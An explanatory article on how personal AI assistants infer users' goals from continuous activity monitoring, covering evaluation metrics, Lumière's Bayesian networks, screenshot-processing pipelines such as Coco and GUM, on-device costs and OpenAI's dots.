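# Inferring user goals from continuous activity monitoring in personal AI assistants

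## What it means to infer goals from activity

A personal AI assistant is software that handles everyday tasks for one person, such as finding a file or rearranging a calendar. Many assistants wait for an instruction, but others continuously and automatically record what the person does, through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, connected accounts or sensors. This is called activity monitoring. Goal inference is guessing from that record what the person is trying to do, so that the assistant can offer help before being asked.

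A woman is preparing a quarterly report in a spreadsheet. She selects two columns of figures, opens the Insert menu and pauses. After a few seconds she switches to her mail and searches for last quarter's report.

Suppose a user selects two columns in a spreadsheet, browses a menu, and searches her mail for the last report. An assistant that can see her screen has to judge what she is doing, what she wants, whether help would be useful, and whether this is the moment to offer it. It can see what she is doing almost directly, but it has to infer what she wants. Most likely she wants a chart of the two columns, drawn like the one in the last report. She might instead be looking for an old figure to check a total, or a colleague may have just asked her for the old file, in which case the search has nothing to do with the spreadsheet. Even if she does want a chart, she may know how to insert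 one and only want to see which colours she used last time. And even a good suggestion can make her lose her train of thought if it comes at the wrong moment.

An assistant can get any of these right and the next one wrong. For example, it can identify the chart correctly and still annoy the user.

### Goals, needs and intentions

Researchers have separate names for the first two judgements. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, use "activity recognition" for labelling raw data (this stretch of clicks is menu browsing) and "goal recognition" for inferring the objective behind a series of such actions. Plan recognition means inferring both the goal and the steps, past and future, that lead to it. Whether something counts as a goal or a step depends on the scale. In their example, going to the bakery is a goal for someone leaving the house but a step for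 someone who wants bread, and getting bread is a step towards lunch. Similarly, inserting a chart is the goal of the menu clicks and a step in finishing the report. "What does she want?" therefore has several correct answers, and an assistant has to pick the level at which it can help.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) gives the definition that best suits an assistant. It defines goals as the tasks or subtasks at the focus of a user's attention, and needs as information or automated actions that would reduce the time or effort of reaching those goals. People with the same goal can have different needs because they differ in skill. A newcomer and an expert can both want the same chart, but the newcomer needs to learn where the chart command is, while the expert needs the old file.

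"Intention" is a worse word than either because some researchers use it to mean the goal and others the whole plan. "Intent recognition" also often means working out what a user is asking for in ordinary language. "Goal" avoids this ambiguity, and Van-Horenbeke and Peer note that several authors discourage "intention" because of it.

An assistant needs to estimate separately whether it is a good time to help. Lumière, a Microsoft research system that watched people use the Excel spreadsheet program, computed probabilities for what the user needed and a separate probability that the user would welcome help right then. In one demonstration, the system offered help after a user had searched through several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused, much as the woman with the quarterly report has just done. A decade later, *Like an Intuitive and Courteous Butler* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati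 and colleagues, 2009) described an assistant for desktop tasks that also treated finding potentially helpful actions and deciding when it was appropriate to perform them as separate problems.

Recent papers divide the problem slightly differently. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) distinguishes when to intervene, whether intervening is appropriate at that moment, and how to respond. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests assistants on more than 500 hours of recorded computer use, has only "when" and "how". At each moment, its model takes in everything observed so far and stored information about the user, then returns 1 (help) or 0 (stay silent). It writes the help only after a 1. The 1-or-0 output is easy to score, but it merges two of the four judgements. A 0 could mean that the user needs nothing, or that she needs something but is busy, and a developer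 would fix those two cases in different ways.

### What the assistant stores, and who speaks first

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of the terms for the steps between recording a user's activity and offering help. An observation is one recorded item, such as a screenshot, a notification or a saved file. A proposition is a statement about the user in ordinary language, which the system infers from observations and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The propositions together make up the user model. In the paper's example, a friend's wedding invitation on the screen supports "User is invited to friend's wedding" with confidence 1.0. The proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because nothing on the screen states it.

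For the woman with the spreadsheet, a user model might hold three propositions after the mail search:

- She is preparing the quarterly report: 0.9
- She wants a chart like last quarter's: 0.6
- She does not know how to make one: 0.2

When a user pauses, an assistant can observe the pause, but it can only infer that she is stuck. The inference may be false, since she may have paused to answer the phone. Many problems with these systems start when software treats an inference like this as an observation.

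A reactive assistant waits for a request, while a proactive one starts the exchange. *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2007) describes a proactive assistant as one that anticipates needs, opportunities and problems and acts on its own initiative to address them. A proactive offer is help that the assistant proposes without a request, such as a small panel reading "Insert a chart like the one in last quarter's report?" A reactive assistant can misread a request, but unlike a proactive one, it can't interrupt the user or be blamed for not offering help.

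### Counting hits and misses

Suppose the assistant has 200 moments in a working week when it could speak, and the user keeps an honest diary of when she would have liked help. The number is invented to keep the example simple.

| | She wanted help | She did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant made an offer | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Assistant stayed silent | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

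The 18 unwanted offers are false alarms, and the 8 times she wanted help but got no offer are missed opportunities. Precision is the share of offers that she wanted, 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of moments needing help at which the assistant offered it, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Tang and colleagues write that low precision produces alert fatigue, so people start to ignore the assistant or switch it off, and that low recall leaves people to interrupt their work and look for help themselves.

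Plain accuracy, the share of all 200 moments that the assistant handled correctly, looks much better at (12 + 162) / 200 = 87%. But it is nearly worthless here, because an assistant that never said anything would score 90% by being right at the 180 moments when she wanted nothing. A silent assistant will score high on accuracy whenever the need for help is rare.

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. An assistant that spoke at all 200 moments would have perfect recall and a precision of 10%. One that spoke once, at the single most obvious moment, could have perfect precision and a recall of 5%. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number:

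F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the week in the table, this gives 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 1.00 = 0.48. The assistant that talks constantly gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average of its two scores would be a misleadingly high 0.55.

Real systems fall into this trap. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests AI models on streaming video filmed from the wearer's point of view. On the notification part of the test, recall reached 79.5%, but precision was almost always in single digits because the models were sending notifications more or less indiscriminately. The best F1 score was 19.0%. On the intervention part, the problem was the reverse. The model with the highest precision, 22.2%, hardly ever spoke, and its recall was only 0.7%.

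F1 counts a false alarm and a missed opportunity as equally bad, though the user may not. Every number in the table also depends on knowing when she wanted help. Nobody keeps the diary in practice, so researchers use a proxy. Tang and colleagues recorded when people turned to an AI chatbot, which accounted for 7,222 of their 28,528 recorded events. This proxy is sensible but imperfect, because a person can want help without opening a chatbot, or open one when an uninvited suggestion would have annoyed her.

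Calibration, which the table does not show, is how closely the assistant's confidence scores match how often its guesses are right. Suppose the assistant gives a score of 0.6 to each of fifty guesses about her goals. It is well calibrated at that level if thirty prove right, and overconfident if only fifteen do. A system that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low where it tends to be wrong. Calibration matters because the decision to speak usually depends on the score. Lumière displayed help when its probability passed a threshold that the user could set, and a threshold of 0.6 does what she expects only if the guesses above it are right about as often as their scores imply.

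### From plan libraries to screen readers

Artificial intelligence researchers began studying this problem in the late 1970s under the name of plan recognition. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a theory of how people understand what others do. In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished intended recognition, in which the person arranges her actions so that the observer will understand them, from keyhole recognition, in which the observer just watches. Activity monitoring is keyhole recognition, which is the harder case. In 1986 Kautz and Allen proposed that the observer should look for the smallest set of plans that accounts for every action. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, illustrates the idea with a person who gets a gun and goes to a bank. He could be planning to go hunting and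 also to cash a check, but a robbery explains both actions with one plan, so the observer concludes that he is planning a robbery. This method ignores how likely each plan is to begin with, and Kautz granted that a probabilistic approach has a major strength here because it can take those differences into account. Charniak and Goldman developed such an approach in 1993. Most of this research relied on plan libraries, which *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes as encoding all the plans that the observed person might be carrying out. Somebody had to write the library, and the system could not recognize a plan that was missing from it.

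Microsoft began the Lumière project in 1993 and had an Excel prototype to show by January 1994. The prototype used probabilities to weigh the evidence from clicks and pauses and covered about 40 kinds of problem, but it needed a special version of Excel that reported what the user was doing. A descendant shipped in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, which dropped the unprompted offers of help and gave its inferences only when the user asked. Every new application or sensor needed its own custom connection, which held the field back for a long time. Models that can read a screenshot removed much of that obstacle. Shaikh and colleagues' system takes in anything a large model can process, and its propositions can be any statement in ordinary language and don't have to come from a predefined library. Companies have followed. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a version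 of ChatGPT that continuously monitors a user's screen, meetings and calls could arrive within six months, according to IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026). That December OpenAI extended its "dots" to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, as announced in its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The company describes dots as proactive personal assistants that "find ways to help before you ask".

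### Why this is an alignment problem

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want. When the woman types a request, she states her goal and can check the result against it. When the assistant makes a proactive offer, she hasn't stated a goal, so it acts on its own estimate of what she wants. If that estimate is wrong, a more capable assistant will carry out the wrong task more thoroughly.

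When an assistant acts on its estimate of a user's goal, it also changes the evidence for that estimate. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, first presented in 1999, pointed out that no plan recognition system they knew of properly handled this case, which every assistant will meet. The assistant infers a person's plan and does something on her behalf, and her next actions are then partly a response to what it did. Horvitz and colleagues had seen this happen with human experts in the assistant's place. The experts sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen and typed advice. When the advice didn't fit the user's goal, users often took it seriously anyway and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed the goal, and kept advising.

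An assistant that learns from accepted offers can make the same mistake, and so can anyone who uses them to score it. Suppose she followed 4 of the 12 welcome offers in the table only because they appeared on her screen, and would have been better off without them. Precision then drops from 40% to 27% (8 of 30) and recall from 60% to 50% (8 of 16), although the log of her clicks would be identical.

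The consequences grow when the assistant acts as well as talks. Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their user model, looked up places to rent a suit without being asked, but it is designed not to take irreversible steps such as ordering one. OpenAI gives the example of a dot that notices a price drop on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In both cases, the assistant does much of the work before the user has confirmed that she wants it.

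## Choosing what to observe and recording it

An assistant can only infer a goal from what it records, and each source records a different part of the day. A log of events inside the spreadsheet program would include almost everything the woman with the quarterly report does until she switches to her mail, and nothing after that. Her calendar would show none of this work, but it might show that the report is due on Friday.

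| Source | What it could show about her goal | What it misses | Cost to process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input events in the spreadsheet | Two columns selected, Insert menu open, a pause | The mail search | Tiny, once someone has built the connection |
| Screenshots | The figures themselves, the menu, the words she searches for | Anything off the screen or between captures | High, because a model has to read images |
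| Notifications | A colleague asking for the old file | Work that triggers no message | Low, because the content is already text |
| Connected mail and calendar | Last quarter's report, the deadline, the recipients | What she is doing this minute | Low per message, but accounts can be large |
| Microphone | Her asking a colleague which colours to use | Silent work | Continuous transcription |
| Camera or gaze tracker | Whether she is looking at the menu or at her phone | What she wants from the menu | High for continuous video |
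| Wearable | Whether she is at her desk or out walking | Everything on the screen | Low |

### What each source is good for

Input events are the most exact record, but they are hard to get. An entry such as "Insert menu opened, 10:42:07" takes a few bytes and leaves no doubt about what happened. For Lumière, the Excel team helped Horvitz and colleagues with a special version of Excel that reported visits to menus, the opening and closing of dialog boxes, and the selection of cells, rows, columns and charts. The researchers still couldn't get every event they wanted, and had to redefine some of their evidence to fit what Excel could report.

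Screenshots need no such help from a program's makers, because a vision model (an AI model that takes images as input) can read them. But a screen also shows much that the person is ignoring. The woman's mail window might list forty messages when she cares about one. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and whose model is instructed not to treat visible content as proof of a lasting preference. Gaze tracking would address the problem more directly. The Lumière team was already pursuing it in the 1990s, reasoning that even a rough estimate of where someone is looking adds to the information from the mouse and keyboard.

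Notifications can help explain why someone has switched tasks. If a colleague's message arrived ten seconds before the mail search, the search would be much more likely to be unrelated to the chart. Most notifications don't help in this way, though. Shaikh, first author of the general user model paper, missed a conference registration deadline in a period when email notifications were also arriving about an ice cream recipe and a job at a startup.

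Connected accounts provide information about days and weeks, while the screen covers only seconds. OpenAI gives the example of a dot catching an unexpected increase in its user's internet bill, which requires access to the bills but not to the screen. Accounts are weak on timing, because mail and calendar can show that the report is due on Friday and that she is not in a meeting, but not that she has been staring at a menu for eight seconds.

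There is much less evidence on microphones and wearables. Shaikh and colleagues describe how their system could take transcribed speech from a microphone, but the sources they built and describe in detail are the screen and notifications. They tried health data once, when the first author exported exercise logs and step counts as text files and fed them in with no other preparation. The system produced the proposition, with confidence 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of routine exercise. Step counts contain no deadlines, so the system must have combined them with what it already had from the computer. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a wearable is more useful as an addition to a screen record than as a substitute for one.

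### From clicks to "menu surfing"

A raw event log is exact but too fine-grained to say much about a goal. Horvitz and colleagues therefore wrote a small language for combining low-level events into higher-level ones, which they gave names like "menu surfing", "mouse meandering" and "menu jitter". Its main operators are:

- Rate(x, t): how many times event x occurs within t seconds or t commands
- Oneof({x, y, ...}, t): at least one of the listed events occurs within t
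- All({x, y, ...}, t): every listed event occurs at least once within t, in any order
- Seq(x, y, ..., t): the events occur in this order within t
- TightSeq(x, y, ..., t): the same, with no other event in between
- Dwell(t): the user does nothing for at least t seconds

Designers could join these with "and", "or" and "not", and build new events out of ones they had already defined. They could define menu surfing as Rate(menu opened, 10 seconds) being at least 3 while Oneof({any command}, 10 seconds) is false, which means the user has opened at least three menus in ten seconds and chosen nothing. The moment when the woman gets stuck is Seq(columns selected, Insert menu opened, 30 seconds) followed by Dwell(5 seconds).

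Two further features handled differences in how people issue commands and how fast they work. Saving a file with the toolbar icon and saving it from the keyboard both became "file saved", since the goal is the same. Time could also be scaled to each person's usual pace. If the woman normally issues a command every two seconds and a colleague issues one every six, her five-second pause corresponds to a fifteen-second pause for him. Without this adjustment, a slow but contented worker would always appear to be stuck.

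The team chose which patterns to look for by studying the human experts who had watched Excel users from another room. Six classes of evidence came out of this:

- Search: exploring several menus, scrolling through text, clicking on things that do nothing
- Focus of attention: selecting an object or lingering on one part of a document
- Introspection: a sudden pause after activity, or a marked slowing down
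- Undesired effects: undoing an action, or closing a dialog box just after opening it
- Inefficient command sequences: doing by hand what a shortcut would do faster
- Content: what the document contains, how it is structured, and how the user works with it

The first five classes need only events. The sixth needs some understanding of the document, and Horvitz and colleagues mostly left it out of their first systems because they had no practical way to supply the common-sense knowledge it required. So Lumière could detect that someone had selected two columns and paused over a menu, but not that the columns held this quarter's revenue and last quarter's. Today's vision models are good at understanding a document's content, which was Lumière's weakest point.

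The Office Assistant, the product that shipped, used much less of this. It covered thousands of possible goals in each program, compared with Lumière's 40 or so problems in Excel, but it used only the most recent actions from a small set of simple ones. When the user typed a question, it ignored the actions altogether, so someone who selected two columns and then typed "chart" got the same answer as someone who typed it with an empty sheet open.

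### From screenshots to text

Recent systems replace the hand-written patterns with a pipeline that turns pictures of the screen into written descriptions. It has four steps.

The first is to capture the screen when the user does something. Shaikh and colleagues' software takes a screenshot when it detects keyboard or mouse input, so an untouched computer produces no images. A pause then shows up only as a gap between two timestamps, so every later step has to preserve the timestamps. Anything that appears on the screen by itself, such as an incoming message, goes unrecorded until the next keystroke or click. This is one reason to collect notifications separately.

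The second step is to drop near-identical frames. Coco groups screenshots into short windows of activity and always keeps the first and last frame of each. It keeps a frame in between only if it differs enough from the last one kept. Coco measures this difference by mean squared error, which is the squared difference in colour value at each pixel, averaged over the whole image. When Coco drops a frame, it attaches the clicks and keystrokes from that frame to the next one it keeps.

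Shao and colleagues set the threshold at 8,000 when they tested the method's speed. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so a pixel that flips from black to white contributes 255², or 65,025, and about 12% of the screen would have to flip completely to reach the threshold. If the Insert menu covers 6% of the screen and changes the colours beneath it by 60 levels, opening it produces an error of only 0.06 × 60² = 216. When a user opens and closes three menus within one window, the system may therefore record the clicks but no picture of any menu, although menu surfing was among the best clues in Lumière. A lower threshold would help (the same team used 2,000 when building a test set), but there would be more images to process.

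Third, a vision model transcribes the frames that remain. In Shaikh and colleagues' system, a 72-billion-parameter model writes down what changed on the screen and describes what the user did across up to ten distinct frames. Coco uses a much smaller model for more tasks. In a single response, the model writes a short observation, the user's likely immediate goal, a yes or no on whether to offer help, and the reason.

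The last step is to store the text. Shaikh and colleagues label each observation with its source, time and an identifier, so that a proposition can link to its evidence. Text takes up little space and is easy to search, but any detail the transcription leaves out is lost once the image is deleted. Coco's long-term memory consists of text, but it also has to keep some screenshots temporarily because it later trains on the ones it based past decisions on.

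Writing all these descriptions takes time, which an assistant could save by answering only yes or no. Shao and colleagues tested this on recordings of 108 computer tasks, with another AI model playing the part of users who wanted different amounts of help. With a model of 9 billion parameters and instructions refined for each user, the full version of Coco reached an F1 score of 0.48. It scored 0.39 without the accumulated record and 0.30 when the model gave only its decision. The full version kept its advantage in every combination of model and training method they tried except one, in which a larger model fine-tuned for each user did very slightly better when it gave only the decision.

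### Running it on the user's own machine

Screenshots are about the most revealing data a computer can produce, which is a clear reason to run the model on the user's own machine (on-device processing) so that the raw recordings stay there. The workload makes this difficult. Shao and colleagues replayed 30 minutes of one author's computer use, cut into 15-second windows, and merged any window with fewer than two actions into the next, which left 80 requests to the model. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce 1,280 requests for one person, each with several images.

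Because of the merging, if someone stops for a whole window, the model receives the pause only together with whatever the person does next. This hardly mattered in the replay, since the aim was to measure speed. But an assistant built the same way could not offer the woman a chart while she was still hesitating over the menu.

Dropping frames reduces the work in two ways. There are fewer images to process, and the model can also reuse more of what it has already processed. A language model has to work through its whole input before it writes a word, but it can skip the opening stretch if that is identical to the opening of an earlier input and the intermediate results are still in memory. Engineers call these stored results the KV cache. Two screenshots that differ by a few typed letters can count as different inputs, so the model has to process both, and the surplus images push useful results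 out of memory. On the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, frame selection raised the share of reused input from 26.7% to 45.2%. On an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, it went from 27.1% to 45.2%. The wait for the model's first word improved by a factor of more than 1.7. (Nvidia makes both machines, and employed or hosted much of the team.)

Those results come from the replay, which left out the accumulated record and the user's learned preferences. In a real user's work, with both included and frame selection on, reuse averaged only 28 to 29%, so 45% is not a reliable figure for developers to plan around. The lower figure doesn't show that frame selection stopped helping, because Shao and colleagues report no comparable run of real use without it.

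Speed in real use was acceptable on one machine and marginal on the other. The graphics card, running the 9-billion-parameter model, averaged 2.8 seconds per request and finished 95% of requests within 7 seconds. The DGX Spark, which has more memory, ran a model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It averaged 7.5 seconds per request, but one request in twenty took longer than 18.7 seconds, by which time the woman may have found the old report and worked out the colours herself.

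Coco also has to learn from the user's reactions on the same hardware it uses for observation, so Shao and colleagues gave observation priority over learning. Small revisions wait until the user has been inactive for a minute, and heavier training waits for a longer break or for the user to switch observation off. If the user comes back during training, it saves its progress and pauses.

This setup is much smaller than the one Shaikh and colleagues used in 2025, which read screens with a 72-billion-parameter model alongside a second large model running on secure servers. It still needs much more powerful hardware than an office laptop. Shao and colleagues have not systematically measured energy use, which could by itself determine whether the system is practical on battery power. Only the monitoring runs locally. To help the user, Coco sends the task to a larger model in the cloud, and it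 may also send some of what it has recorded about the user.

### What products observe in December 2026

OpenAI's dots are the most widely available example, and they don't rely on watching the user's screen. *Getting started with your dot* (OpenAI) says that a dot starts from ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and works with the apps the user connects and a computer of its own. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that its computer is in the cloud and has a browser. Between conversations, a dot can look through the connected apps and run scheduled checks, within the read-only limits described in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026).

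For the woman with the report, a dot connected to her mail could find last quarter's version overnight and have it ready in the morning. It could not tell from her mail that she had opened the Insert menu and stopped. The distinction between reading connected accounts and watching the user work may be starting to weaken, since posttoday (2026), a Thai news site, lists real-time tracking of work and help during meetings among the features of the December release. Neither feature necessarily involves a microphone or a view of the screen. For example, a calendar entry and a shared document can support a good deal of help in a meeting.

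Dots take a lot of compute to run, even without a stream of screenshots. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that this was part of the reason for first limiting the feature to Pro subscribers. OpenAI says efficiency improvements made it possible to extend dots to the cheaper Plus plan in December.

Some available software does record the screen, but it is mostly for people willing to set it up themselves. Screenpipe records the screen and audio and stores both locally. Shaikh and colleagues have released their user model as an open-source package that can record the screen and notifications on Macs. Coco's code is also public, but using it requires the hardware.

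Unlike connected apps, the always-watching ChatGPT that Altman described in August 2026 would give OpenAI second-by-second evidence, including the pause over the menu. It had been announced but not released by early December, and his six-month estimate runs to February 2027. OpenAI would have to handle the kind of workload that Coco's designers struggled to fit on one machine. If ChatGPT made requests at the same rate as their replay, a million users working eight-hour days would generate 1.28 billion requests a day.

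## Turning a record of activity into a guess about the goal

The assistant's record now shows that the woman with the quarterly report selected two columns, opened the Insert menu, paused, and searched her mail for last quarter's file. The record doesn't mention a chart, but there are two main ways an assistant could guess that she is making one. Its designers can list the possible goals in advance and have the software calculate a probability for each, as Horvitz and colleagues did in Lumière. Anyone can check this calculation, but it covers only the goals the designers thought of. Alternatively, a language model can read the record and describe in ordinary language what she seems to be doing, as in the General User Model (GUM) of Shaikh and colleagues. The model can come up with almost any goal, but it is much less clear where its confidence scores come from.

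### Lumière's network

Lumière used Bayesian networks, diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. In the main diagram of Horvitz and colleagues, a user's goal and competence with the software influence what the user needs, and the needs influence what the user does with the mouse and keyboard. Competence depends on the user's background and any earlier help. The goal also affects the document, for example whether it contains a chart and whether that chart is on the screen.

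A user's goals lead to their actions, but an assistant sees the actions and has to infer the goal. It can do this with Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory. The rule raises the probability of goals that made the observed actions likely and lowers the probability of the others.

A smaller network in the same paper estimates whether the user would welcome help. The user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect the chance that she wants it. A user who wants help is more likely to pause after activity and to have recently searched through several menus. The network also includes distraction as a separate cause of pauses.

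Suppose, for example, that the woman wants help at 10% of moments and something unrelated distracts her at 20%, independently of each other. She pauses with probability 80% if either is true and 10% if neither is. A pause then raises the probability that she wants help from 10% to 27%. If a menu search is five times as likely when she wants help as when she doesn't, seeing one as well raises it to 65%. Now the assistant learns that her phone rang just before the pause. The call accounts for the pause, so the probability drops to 36%, the same as if the assistant knew only about the menu search. Statisticians call this adjustment "explaining away", and a fixed rule such as "offer help after five seconds of inactivity" can't make it.

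The Lumière team worked with experts to draw the networks and estimate the probabilities, including separate estimates of what beginners and more experienced users would need. Users could state their own level. Lumière could also adjust its estimate based on which help topics they spent time on and whether they completed "indicator tasks", which show competence. It stored this profile in the operating system, so the profile was kept between sessions. If the woman has inserted ten charts this year, the probability that she needs instructions for an eleventh should be low. The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped kept no such profile and did not reason about competence.

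If the user typed a question, Lumière used it as evidence alongside the user's actions. A separate model recognized about 600 terms and estimated probabilities for what the user needed, which Lumière combined with the probabilities from the actions by weighted multiplication. A vague question could therefore be enough to identify the need. For example, if the actions suggested a chart or a table, and the word "colours" suggested a chart or cell formatting, the chart would rank highest because it was the only option both sources favoured.

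### Working through the spreadsheet example

Suppose the assistant considers only three goals: making a chart, formatting the figures and adding them up. It gives them prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, because the user spends more of her spreadsheet time on formatting than on charts. It then sees her select two columns, open the Insert menu and pause.

Someone has to estimate how likely these actions would be under each goal. This is called the likelihood. Say it is 0.6 if she is making a chart and 0.1 if she is doing either of the other things. Likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, because each answers a separate question. Bayes' rule combines them with the priors:

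P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(actions) is the sum of the products in the fourth column below. Dividing by this sum makes the results add up to 1.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a chart | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Format the figures | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Add up the figures | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
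| Total | 1.0 | | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Making a chart started as the least likely goal and is now the most likely. It is still far from certain, because she makes charts fairly rarely. With equal priors, the same actions would have given it a probability of 0.75.

Next she searches her mail for last quarter's report. Lumière could not have seen this, since it received events only from Excel, but the arithmetic is the same for evidence from any source. The posteriors become the new priors. Say the search has a likelihood of 0.4 if she is making a chart, since she may want to copy the old one, and 0.2 under each of the other goals. The products are 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24, 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, which add up to 0.32. Dividing by that gives:

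- Make a chart: 0.75
- Format the figures: 0.16
- Add up the figures: 0.09

Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so likelihoods of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 would have given the same answer. If she searched her mail equally often whatever she was doing, the search would not have changed the probabilities.

Robotics researchers still use this method. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) applies it to a person operating a robot from a distance. It starts with equal priors and updates the probability of each candidate goal from the operator's control commands and gaze. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that each observation is independent of earlier ones once the goal is known, and that commands and gaze are independent of each other.

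Assumptions like these can easily fail in a spreadsheet. Suppose the woman closes the Insert menu and opens it again because she clicked in the wrong place. If the software treats this as new, independent evidence with the same likelihoods, the probability of a chart rises from 0.60 to 0.90, although the assistant has learned almost nothing new. Repeated misclicks would push the probability even higher. Lumière's higher-level events partly prevent this, because three quick menu openings can count as one instance of "menu surfing".

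Knowing her probable goal also doesn't tell the assistant what she needs. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that she doesn't know how to insert a chart. If she doesn't, she needs instructions with probability 0.7 and the old report with probability 0.2. If she does, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. The probability that she wants a chart and needs instructions is then 0.75 × (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.17, and the probability that she wants a chart and needs the old report is 0.75 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.39. An assistant that offered a tutorial just because she probably wants a chart would usually be offering the wrong thing.

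### When old evidence loses weight

People change goals, so a menu the user opened an hour ago should count for less than one opened just now. Horvitz and colleagues tried several ways to give older actions less weight.

One approach was to include the goal at each moment as a separate variable, with an arrow from each moment's goal to the next. This is a Markov model, in which the current goal depends on the one just before it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she switches to one of the other two goals between the pause and the mail search, with each equally likely. The probability of a chart then falls from 0.60 to 0.56 before the search, and the search raises it to 0.72 instead of 0.75. This approach is principled, but reasoning explicitly about time makes a network considerably more complicated.

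Lumière's designers also used an approach that needs less computation. It infers only the present goal and makes the likelihoods depend on the age of the evidence. For certain observations, experts set an evidential horizon, which is how long an observation keeps its full weight, measured in seconds or in user actions. After that, the likelihood decays along a curve the experts chose, such as a straight line or an exponential. For an exponential curve, they set a half-life in user actions.

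The likelihood doesn't decay to zero. It decays towards the probability of *not* seeing the action under that goal. In the example, someone making a chart selects two columns, opens the Insert menu and pauses with probability 0.6, and so fails to do so with probability 0.4. For the other two goals, the probability of not seeing these actions is 0.9. For an exponential curve, this amounts to:

likelihood = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) × 0.5^(n / h)

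Here L₁ is the likelihood when the evidence is fresh, L₀ is the value for evidence not seen, n is the number of actions since the horizon passed, and h is the half-life. With a horizon of 5 actions and a half-life of 10, and leaving out the mail search, the probability of a chart changes like this:

| Actions since the pause | Likelihood if making a chart | Likelihood if formatting or adding up | Probability of a chart |
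|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Very many | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

One half-life after the horizon, the evidence has no effect and the probability that she wants a chart returns to its prior of 0.20. It then keeps falling, because the software now treats her as someone who hasn't opened the Insert menu lately, and people who want charts usually have. This makes sense if she has inserted the chart and moved on, but much less if she has since been searching her mail for the old one. A longer half-life reduces the problem, but the assistant will then keep offering charts to someone who has finished with them.

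Counting actions instead of seconds has a similar weakness. If she goes to lunch just after opening the menu, the assistant records no actions while she is away, so it gives the evidence the same weight when she returns. That works if she picks up where she left off, but not if she decided over lunch to drop the chart.

The team also had to choose when to run the calculation. They tried running it at regular intervals, after particular events, with a combination of the two, and when the computer was idle. Some of their networks covered a whole application, while others handled a single situation. One dealt only with the Start button in Windows 95 and ran when someone lingered in its menu or kept coming back to it.

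### How GUM writes its guesses

GUM gives a language model written descriptions of what was on the screen and asks it for propositions about the user. It has no list of goals or table of likelihoods. Shaikh and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, to write and revise the propositions.

In the Propose step, the model first explains how the observations relate to the user, then writes the proposition. In the paper's running example, the observations are screenshots of the first author switching between a writing program and YouTube. The model explains that the user seems distracted, moving between an ice cream recipe video and intermittent typing. Its proposition is "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." Writing the explanation first tends to improve a model's answers, and it gives the user something to check.

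For the woman with the spreadsheet, the explanation might be that she paused over the Insert menu and then looked for last quarter's report, which probably contains a similar chart. The proposition might be "User wants a chart like the one in last quarter's report."

The model then scores its confidence from 1 to 10, which the software converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt includes instructions to score conservatively and a warning that the user may only have glanced at an application that appears on the screen. Scores of 8 to 10 require explicit, direct evidence that the user is actively engaged with the application. Shaikh and colleagues found that asking for a score worked better than using the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words, which tend to be overconfident.

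It is hard to say exactly what such a score means. In the paper's examples, the ice cream proposition has a confidence of 10 in one place and 6 in another. This may be a slip in preparing the examples, but no formula rules out either number. Shaikh and colleagues cite research suggesting that the way language models learn from their prompts can be "loosely interpreted as Bayesian updates", but this doesn't give a developer a likelihood to inspect or correct.

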